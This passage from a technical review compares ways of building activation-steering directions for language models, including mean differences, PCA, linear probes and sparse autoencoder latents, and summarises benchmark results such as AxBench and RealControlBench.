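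If the variance along the second axis is only 0.5, the first component is the trait direction (1.25 against 0.5). But centring the differences subtracts their mean, which is the signal, so only noise is left and the first component is wrong again.

| Noise variance on the second axis | Treatment of the differences | Trait axis | Second axis | First component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Not centred | 1.25 | 4 | Noise |
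| 0.5 | Not centred | 1.25 | 0.5 | Trait |
| 0.5 | Centred | 0.25 | 0.5 | Noise |
| 0.5 | Signs flipped at random, then centred | 1.25 | 0.5 | Trait |

The last row shows why Zou and colleagues reverse every other pair. Multiplying a difference by −1 doesn't change its square, so the values 1.25 and 0.5 stay the same. But after the reversal the differences average to about zero, so centring barely changes them. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) does the same with a random sign for each pair. These sign changes matter because scikit-learn's PCA always centres its input.

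*EasySteer* (2025), a steering library, offers another safe version that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations. Each pair becomes half the difference and its negative, which already sum to zero.

In general, if μ is the mean difference and the noise along μ is uncorrelated with the noise at right angles to it, uncentred PCA finds μ when

‖μ‖² + noise variance along μ > largest noise variance at right angles to μ

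*Large Signal Libraries* (2026) proves the exact condition for financial trading signals rather than model activations. Centring removes ‖μ‖² from the left side of the condition and leaves the right side unchanged. Flipping signs protects against this, but it can't help when the noise is too large, as in the table's first row.

If the noise is correlated, the first component tilts towards it, but the mean doesn't. In the example with variances of 0.25 and 0.5, a covariance of 0.2 between the axes turns the first component 14 degrees away from the trait. The best linear probe turns 22 degrees the other way because it cancels the noise, much as ICA's reading vectors cancel other components.

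However, the mean also keeps any other consistent difference within the pairs. If the matching answer were "A" in 60% of the questions, the mean difference would be (1, 0.4), 22 degrees off the intended direction. Making "A" the matching answer in half of the questions prevents this.

### Published comparisons

Im and Li prove that if you add the same vector to every activation without the trait, the mean difference brings them closest, in average squared distance, to their partners with the trait. This holds for any data, but moving an activation closer to its partner doesn't guarantee the intended change in the output.

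They also tested all four methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, using seven sets of A/B questions. Averaged over the seven sets, accuracy at choosing the target behavior was 75% with mean differences, 57% with the probe and 53% with either kind of PCA. On questions about refusal, adding the mean difference gave the matching answer an average probability of 88%, and subtracting it gave 23%. PCA on the differences gave 64% and 63%, so its vector had almost no effect.

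This is weak evidence against PCA as Zou and colleagues use it. Im and Li write that the first component is undefined when all the differences are identical, but this is true only if PCA centres the differences without flipping signs. Uncentred PCA would return the shared difference exactly. Im and Li also gave the PCA vectors a length of 1 and multiplied them by at most 3, while the mean difference kept its natural length, so the PCA vectors may have been too short. The answer letters could also have accounted for most of the variance, as in the example.

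PCA did better in Zou and colleagues' own comparison. They looked for a direction representing how pleasant a scenario is, and tested whether each method's direction could classify scenarios, steer the model's text, and reduce accuracy when removed. The mean difference did best overall, and PCA did well on all three tests. Logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, classified scenarios most accurately but barely steered the model.

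More recent results are closer. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built pairs from 1,014 questions, each with and without an added instruction such as "Answer in lowercase". They then steered the model on new questions without the instruction and counted how often its answers still followed it.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of differences | 38.0% | 26.4% | 33.4% |
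| PCA of differences | 38.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% |
| PCA of pooled activations | 38.2% | 26.0% | 33.1% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 95.6% | 90.9% | 89.9% |

The three directions perform almost equally well, probably because the added instruction is the main thing that varies, so it dominates both the mean and the variance. All three work much less well than simply giving the model the instruction. For example, none of the internal methods made a model end its answer with a specified sentence.

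On other tasks, no method was consistently best. When Cai and colleagues tried to shorten Llama's reasoning, the mean difference cut its length by 19% but lowered accuracy from 51% to 31%. Pooled PCA cut the length by only 3% but left accuracy at 49%. In a test of recognizing unsafe actions, PCA on the differences raised Gemma's accuracy from 34% to 51%, while the mean difference raised it to 38%.

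Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, also found that the ranking depends on the model and the target. Methods based on mean differences suppressed refusal best, while PCA reduced hallucination well in some models. They suggest that refusal has a sharp boundary that a mean captures well, whereas hallucination may be spread over several directions. But the results don't isolate the effect of PCA, because the two methods that did best on refusal remove a direction from the activations, while the PCA methods add one.

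### Where the activations should come from

The choice of activations can matter more than the choice between PCA and the mean. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) steered three models towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing to answer. An output counted as a success if it showed the target and was still readable.

The average success rate was 48% when the activations came from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behavior, before any answer. It was 20% when they were averaged over an answer that showed the behavior, and 43% when they were averaged over the prompt and answer together. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is in the state where the model is about to produce the behavior.

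They tested the two explanations on tasks such as giving a word's opposite, which are finished once the answer appears. Activations from just before the answer steered far better than activations that included it. Averages over longer answers may work because a model writing in an angry style is still preparing to continue in that style. The same could be true of CAA, which takes activations at the answer letter, because Panickssery and colleagues found that the model typically goes on to justify that answer.

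Activations from just before an answer also reflect the question and the unfinished sentence. Ye and colleagues remove this with a method they call tail subtraction. For the target "dog", the full prompt contains an instruction, three example answers about dogs, a new question and an unfinished answer that ends "I feel less stressed with my". The matched prompt contains only the new question and the unfinished answer. They subtract the matched prompt's activation from the full prompt's, then take the mean or the first principal component of the differences. The table compares this with subtracting the activations of neutral prompts.

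| Model | Mean, neutral prompts | PCA, neutral prompts | Mean, tail subtraction | PCA, tail subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 77% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 65% | 73% | 77% |

PCA was ahead by 7 to 17 points with neutral prompts and by at most 5 with tail subtraction. This fits the idea that the two methods differ less when the pairs are better matched. Unlike Im and Li, the team searched a separate range of strengths for each method, so the arbitrary length of the PCA vector did not put it at a disadvantage. Each score is the best over many layers and strengths, chosen on the same questions used to compute it, so the scores overstate what someone would get in practice.

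Whether PCA does better than the mean also depends on where the activations are taken from. On Gemma, using the last token of an answer without its prompt, PCA on the differences scored 43%, while the mean of the differences scored 50%.

### Number of pairs, layer and strength

Zou and colleagues typically use 5 to 128 pairs, and Ye and colleagues used 16 prompts per target. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. For a rough estimate of how much more pairs can help, suppose the trait adds a vector of length 1 to each difference, in a space of 4,096 dimensions with a noise variance of 0.05 in every direction. The mean of 16 differences would have a cosine of only about 0.27 with the trait, and the mean of 500 about 0.84. By random matrix theory, PCA would reach about 0.16 and 0.83. PCA can therefore do poorly with few pairs even when its condition holds, although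 real noise is less evenly spread than this.

The best layers for steering are usually in the middle. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model and layers 14 and 15 of 40 in the 13B model. Im and Li found that steering the residual stream worked better than steering the attention or MLP outputs.

A principal component has no natural sign or length. EasySteer compares the average projections of the two groups and flips the component if the group with the trait has the lower average. Multiplying the component by its dot product with the mean difference sets its sign and gives it a sensible starting length.

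The final strength needs to be tested on generated text, because too large a multiple makes the text worse. Siu and colleagues searched layers from 25% to 80% of the model's depth and multiples from −3 to 3. They rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a KL divergence of 0.1. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) first chooses the layer by its effect on the behavior, then chooses the strength that has the largest effect while keeping the model's other abilities within set limits. It fixes both before the final test on new examples.

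One component is usually enough for adding a trait. A later component is worth keeping if the mean difference has a clearly nonzero projection onto it. This can happen when two eigenvalues are close and PCA splits the trait between their components. Projecting the mean difference onto the plane they span then recovers a single direction. If the projection onto a later component is near zero, the pairs don't determine whether to add or subtract it. The component may still be useful for removing a trait that takes several forms, such as different ways of refusing.

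Software and researchers still differ on whether to use PCA or the mean by default. *Dialz* (2025), a Python toolkit, uses PCA unless the user asks for the mean, while *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses the mean because it is simpler and well supported. The mean is the safer first choice because it requires no decision about centring, sign or length. Computing both takes little extra work, and if the cosine similarity between them is low, it is worth checking what else varies within the pairs.

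## Steering with contrastive directions and with sparse autoencoder latents

Building a contrastive direction takes labelled examples, while an SAE learns thousands of directions from ordinary, unlabelled text. But someone who wants the model to talk about baseball still has to find the right SAE latent.

Most people find latents to steer with by searching descriptions, such as Neuronpedia's labels. A label describes what activates the latent, which may not match what the model does when someone adds the latent's direction to its activations. Much of the dispute about SAE steering comes from this difference.

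### Adding a direction or clamping a coefficient

The simplest way to steer with a latent f is to add a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation, x′ = x + αd_f, as with a mean difference. Researchers often set α to a multiple of the latent's highest coefficient on ordinary text.

Clamping instead fixes the latent's coefficient at α. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, encode the activation, replace the coefficient z_f with α, decode the result and add back the SAE's original reconstruction error. Everything except latent f cancels, which leaves

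x′ = x + (α − z_f)d_f

Clamping a latent to α = 100 raises it by 100 on a token where it is inactive, raises it by 70 where it is already at 30, and lowers it by 20 where it is at 120. Clamping to zero removes the latent and doesn't change tokens where it was inactive. Subtracting a mean difference changes every token, because it has no threshold.

Some researchers leave out the error term. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) pass on only the decoded activation, so the intervention also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

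### The AxBench comparison

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared SAE latents with contrastive directions, prompting and fine-tuning. It used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma 2 9B (layers 20 and 31), with 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts were Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it. The 72 negative examples were responses that Gemma wrote to other instructions. The supervised methods learned from these 144 examples, while the SAE method used the latent that the label came from.

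The detection test measured how well each direction separated new passages containing the concept from passages without it. Some of the passages without it were deliberately hard, using a related word in a different sense. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random passage with the concept ranks above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, whether it related to the instruction and whether it read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on five instructions and scored it on the other five, so that a strength that did well by chance on the first five would not inflate the result.

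Two of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples show how this scoring works. With an "alcohol" latent clamped, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned about excessive drinking, which scored 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. With a "China" latent clamped, it answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored 0 for instruction and therefore 0 overall.

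The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Win rate against SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE, latent chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE, latent chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
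| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction per concept for both detection and steering.

All the methods that add a fixed direction without training it to steer scored poorly. A method would average about 0.165 if one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero. The mean difference's lead over SAEs depended on the layer. In Gemma 2 9B, the mean difference scored 0.322 and SAEs scored 0.191 at layer 20, but at layer 31 the scores were 0.158 and 0.140.

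### Labels mattered more than the type of factorization

PCA scored below the SAEs on both AxBench tests, so the benchmark doesn't support classical factorization itself. The simple direction that beat the SAEs was the mean difference, which uses the labels.

PCA was also unlikely to find the concept, because Wu and colleagues ran it on the positive examples alone, and PCA can miss a concept that every example shares. Adding the negative examples made no significant difference. They used random pairing for linear artificial tomography, which is Zou and colleagues' PCA procedure.

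Labels aren't sufficient for good steering either, because a direction that detects a concept well can still steer poorly. The linear probe used labels and detected concepts almost perfectly, but it steered worse than PCA. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the SAE latent that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

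The detection test was fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so a large part of the task was recognizing vocabulary typical of each concept.

The setup disadvantaged both the mean difference and the SAEs. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the mean difference also contains the difference between the two models' writing styles. Better-matched pairs might have produced better steering. The SAEs depended on Neuronpedia's labels, which Wu and colleagues say often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. If a label was wrong, the supervised methods could still learn the concept it named, but the SAE latent would not represent that concept.

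### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs did badly because many of the latents were the wrong kind. They multiply each latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to get the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then compute two scores:

- The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list.
- The output score measures how likely the model is to produce a token from the list when they strongly amplify the latent after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

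In samples from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in early layers, and output scores were high in the last third of the layers. One layer-8 latent responded to the word "primary" (input score 0.82), but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it did nothing at moderate strengths and made the model repeat "school" at high ones. A layer-22 latent for hair had an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair.

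They then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B and dropped latents with low output scores.

| Latents included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, original AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, repeated test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement in the preprint, and in the published version they write that SAE steering matches existing supervised methods. Both claims are based on comparing the bottom row with the original AxBench scores. Within the repeated test, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

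The rest of the increase came before any filtering. Arad and colleagues used a different judge and different instructions, and combined the ratings differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages across answers, whereas they averaged each rating across answers and then took the harmonic mean. If one answer has the concept but ignores the instruction, another does the reverse, and both are perfectly fluent, AxBench's method gives 0 and averaging first gives 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, so the new SAE scores aren't comparable with the old scores for mean differences or LoRA.

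The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the threshold, while the supervised methods were scored on all 500 concepts. Filtering still helps someone browsing for latents that work, but it can't supply a good latent for a concept that lacks one.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* proposes selecting latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, in either direction. This rule doesn't need a list of promoted tokens. Latents chosen this way steered 53% better on average than those chosen by output score. Among these latents, the weak link between interpretability and steering disappeared. Part of the gain may come from trying several groups of high-ranking latents and keeping the group that steers best.

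Choosing latents by their association with a task is riskier. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) took the ten latents with the largest association coefficients for each task and steered slightly with each. The median coefficient was 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect. In 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting, the effect had the opposite sign from the coefficient, so the direction of a latent's effect needs to be tested rather than inferred from correlation.

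### New labels from Stack Exchange

In their reply of May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for SAE latents that were active on many tokens of posts with that tag and on few tokens of other posts. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches per forum.

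They steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, using SAEs with 131,000 latents and an L0 of about 10. They clamped each latent at 20 strengths and chose the best by cross-validation. On several forums, the average score was about the same as AxBench's LoRA results (0.60 at layer 20 and 0.58 at layer 31) but lower than the score for prompting.

This is better evidence for SAEs than the earlier rerun, because 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as in AxBench, so a more lenient judge can't explain the improvement. Choosing the strength separately for each latent doesn't explain it either. Jørgensen and Hansen present that as a change from AxBench, but AxBench already chose the strength for each concept.

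The new concepts were easier, though. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because a one-word topic is easier to work into an answer than a long automatic description. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA or compute mean differences on the new concepts, so the LoRA scores come from the original ones. The experiment therefore doesn't compare SAEs and mean differences on the same concepts, although they state in their title that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines".

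Removing the output-score filter lowered performance only modestly, so a label that matches human tags may be enough to find latents that steer. SAEs with many more active latents steered about as well as the very sparse ones. But the method failed on Llama-3.1-8B with the public Llama Scope SAEs, which leaves Gemma as the only model where it has worked.

### One latent against a mean difference

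*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared the two kinds of direction on tasks with objective answers. For each task, Xie ran Gemma 2 with and without an instruction, listed the most active latents at the last token of the prompt in each case, and removed those that appeared in both lists. Xie then steered the model without the instruction, using either one of the remaining latents or the mean difference between the same two sets of activations.

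The last column shows what the model did when Xie put words in the prompt instead of steering.

| Task | Mean difference | Best single latent | Words in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer in JSON | 97.6% | 43.9% | 67.1% ("JSON") |
| Answer in lower case | 95.6% | 92.2% | 80.0% (instruction) |
| Answer in upper case | 65.5% | 81.6% | 70.1% (instruction) |
| GSM8K math, Gemma 2 2B | 13.0% | 18.9% | 18.4% ("Since") |
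| GSM8K math, Gemma 2 9B | 58.7% | 52.2% | 58.2% ("First") |
| SVAMP math, Gemma 2 9B | 56.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% ("to") |

Neither method was better overall. The mean difference was far better at producing JSON, perhaps because several latents each represented part of the format. The two were about equally good at making the model answer in ten other languages. For instructions to include a particular word, Xie found no latent to steer with, because nearly the same latents were active with and without the instruction.

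The math results provide little evidence about reasoning. Gemma 2 9B solved 22.4% of the GSM8K problems without steering, and both methods seem to improve on that a lot. But the mean difference made the model begin with "First", and adding that word to the prompt worked as well as steering. The single latents also made the model begin with particular words, and adding those words to the prompt again worked as well. Eight worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 69.7%.

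Constant steering with a latent made the model repeat "Since" over and over, so Xie reduced the strength during the answer:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)^k

Here t counts the generated tokens. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength falls to 50 by t = 2 and to about 3 by t = 8. The latent therefore mainly determines how the answer starts, which fits the finding that a single opening word has the same effect.

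Labels were again a poor guide to how latents affected the output. Steering with a latent whose label mentioned JSON produced no valid JSON. The latent that worked best for upper case had a label about rules and conditions in user agreements, which often contain passages in capitals.

### Passing a contrastive direction through an SAE

An SAE could also help to explain a contrastive direction by splitting it into latents. However, *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows why simply giving the direction to the encoder as if it were an activation produces misleading results.

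One study computed the mean difference in activations between 340 contrastive pairs about corrigibility (willingness to be corrected or changed) at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, then passed it through a Gemma Scope SAE. It also passed a vector of zeros, which contains nothing to decompose, through the same SAE.

| Latent | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
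| 7589 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

Almost everything in the first column comes from the encoder's offsets. Before the threshold, a latent's value for an activation x is x · e + o, where e is its encoder direction and o is a constant. If two activations differ by v, subtracting their values cancels o and leaves v · e. Encoding v directly gives v · e + o instead, and o dominates this sum because steering vectors are much shorter than activations.

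Making v longer doesn't solve this. Ordinary activations all share a large component that is strongly negative along latent 4888's encoder direction, and the SAE has learned a positive offset to cancel it. The subtraction that produces v removes this shared component, so no multiple of v contains it.

The other problem is that an SAE's code can't be negative, while a contrastive direction contains more of some features and less of others. Of the latents active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts. An SAE has to leave out this part of the difference or represent it in some other way. These latents may not all matter, however, since random variation alone would put the figure near half.

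In the earlier example with three features in a plane, the vector −f₁ represents "less of feature 1". Its dot products with the three encoder directions are −1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the SAE returns half of feature 2 and half of feature 3, although neither has changed. Mayne and colleagues found a real case of this in which latent 14004 was strongly active on prompts rejecting correction and inactive on prompts accepting it. The SAE gave latent 14004 a coefficient of zero and instead gave a positive coefficient to latent 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt. The two latents' directions have a cosine similarity of −0.82.

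Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two activations separately and subtracting the codes. The offsets then affect only ordinary activations, for which the SAE learned them, and the difference between codes can be negative. Because the decoder is linear,

v = (z₊ − z₋)D + (e₊ − e₋)

where e₊ and e₋ are now the two reconstruction errors. If the trait lies mostly in what the SAE fails to reconstruct, the decomposition will miss it. A slower search for a good code also avoids the encoder's offsets, but it still needs a rule for signs, since −f₁ and f₂ + f₃ are the same vector.

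*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a new, small SAE on a collection of steering vectors, without centring the data or giving the decoder an offset. The encoder therefore learns to handle differences, but the coefficients are still non-negative, so a trait and its opposite need separate latents.

### Choosing latents by contrast

Researchers can also use labelled examples to choose which SAE latents to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compares several such methods with ordinary mean differences. The SAE methods add together 100 or more latents, weighted by how active each is on the examples. The table shows success rates for three tasks: choosing between conflicting sources of knowledge, changing sentiment and avoiding toxic text.

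| Model and task | No steering | Mean difference | Linear probe | Latents by mean difference | Latents by mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, knowledge | 38% | 64% | 65% | 68% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38% | 45% | 48% | 60% | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 63% | 68% | 71% | 81% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge | 41% | 60% | 42% | 58% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 39% | 42% | 45% | 47% | 44% |
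| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 63% | 71% | 63% | 74% | 71% |

The combined methods clearly beat the mean difference on Llama but were only about level with it on Gemma. Leaving out irrelevant latents may not explain the gains, because the methods also changed the weights of the latents they kept. They weight each selected latent by its average coefficient on one side of the contrast, so a latent that averages 5 on positive examples and 4 on negative ones contributes 5, whereas it would contribute 1 if weighted by the difference. On Llama's sentiment task, steering with the latents chosen by mean difference also lowered a simple fluency score from 4.43 to 3.98, while the ordinary mean difference lowered it only to 4.37.

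The ranking of latents is also imperfect. When Liu and colleagues replaced the lower half of the top 100 with latents picked at random from slightly further down the list, some of the resulting sets steered better. They suggest that an SAE may split one concept across several similar latents, only some of which rank highly. Including the close neighbours of top latents improved every method on every task, by up to 4.5 points.

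Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chooses latents using how often each is active instead of how strongly. The method adds latents one at a time, choosing each to bring the predicted activation rates closer to those on the target text. It rejects latents that would move the rates too far from those on general text.

Morise tested this by steering a model to ask one of seven types of question, such as questions about causes or about alternatives. On Llama-3.1-8B, four types reached success rates above 90%, and the method beat an earlier contrast-based selection on six of the seven. On Gemma 2 9B, it also beat a prompt asking for the type of question on five of the seven, which is rare for steering. But it used at least 10,000 examples of each type, and the comparison didn't include an ordinary mean difference, which would also benefit from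 that much data.

### With labels, without labels, and when side effects matter

If someone can name the concept, labeled examples cost almost nothing. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per generated example, so 144 examples cost under a cent. In that case, the evidence supports starting with a mean difference, which needs no SAE and beat label-selected latents in AxBench. The replies haven't shown that single latents do better on the same concepts. If a good SAE exists for the model, latents chosen by contrast are worth testing against the mean difference. Where some training is acceptable, ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the mean difference. For an ordinary request, prompting is usually better than any of these methods.

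SAE latents are more useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for. They did better than PCA in AxBench, although semi-NMF beat them in Shafran and colleagues' small steering test. Labels can narrow the search, but the choice should depend on what the model writes when the latent is amplified. Arad and colleagues' output score takes about six seconds per latent on one GPU, or roughly 27 hours for 16,384 latents, so it makes sense to shortlist first.

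Neither approach clearly has fewer side effects. In AxBench, stronger steering made answers less relevant to the instruction with every method, and ReFT-r1 gave the best trade-off. An SAE latent may be better for suppressing something narrow, because clamping the latent to zero leaves most tokens unaffected. AxBench cites an earlier study in which SAEs gave the best trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions in code.

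The effects of adding a latent's direction spread more widely. Duan (2026) steered each of four models with 300 latents, one at a time, in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. Duan measured whether each latent changed the output consistently across contexts, and how many latents in a later layer it disturbed relative to the size of its effect. Statistics computed before steering, such as how close a latent's decoder direction is to others, partly predicted both measures.

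Duan then used these predictions to select latents and tested them on new text. In GPT-2 Small, the selected latents were more consistent and disturbed fewer other latents than those with the worst predictions. Only the improvement in consistency was clear in Pythia-70M, and only the reduction in disturbance was clear in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma 2 2B showed a partial reduction in disturbance. The most useful statistic also differed between models, so a screening rule fitted to one model may not work on another. Because the test used very small changes at a single token, it is suited to shortlisting latents, which then need to be checked on longer answers at the intended strength.
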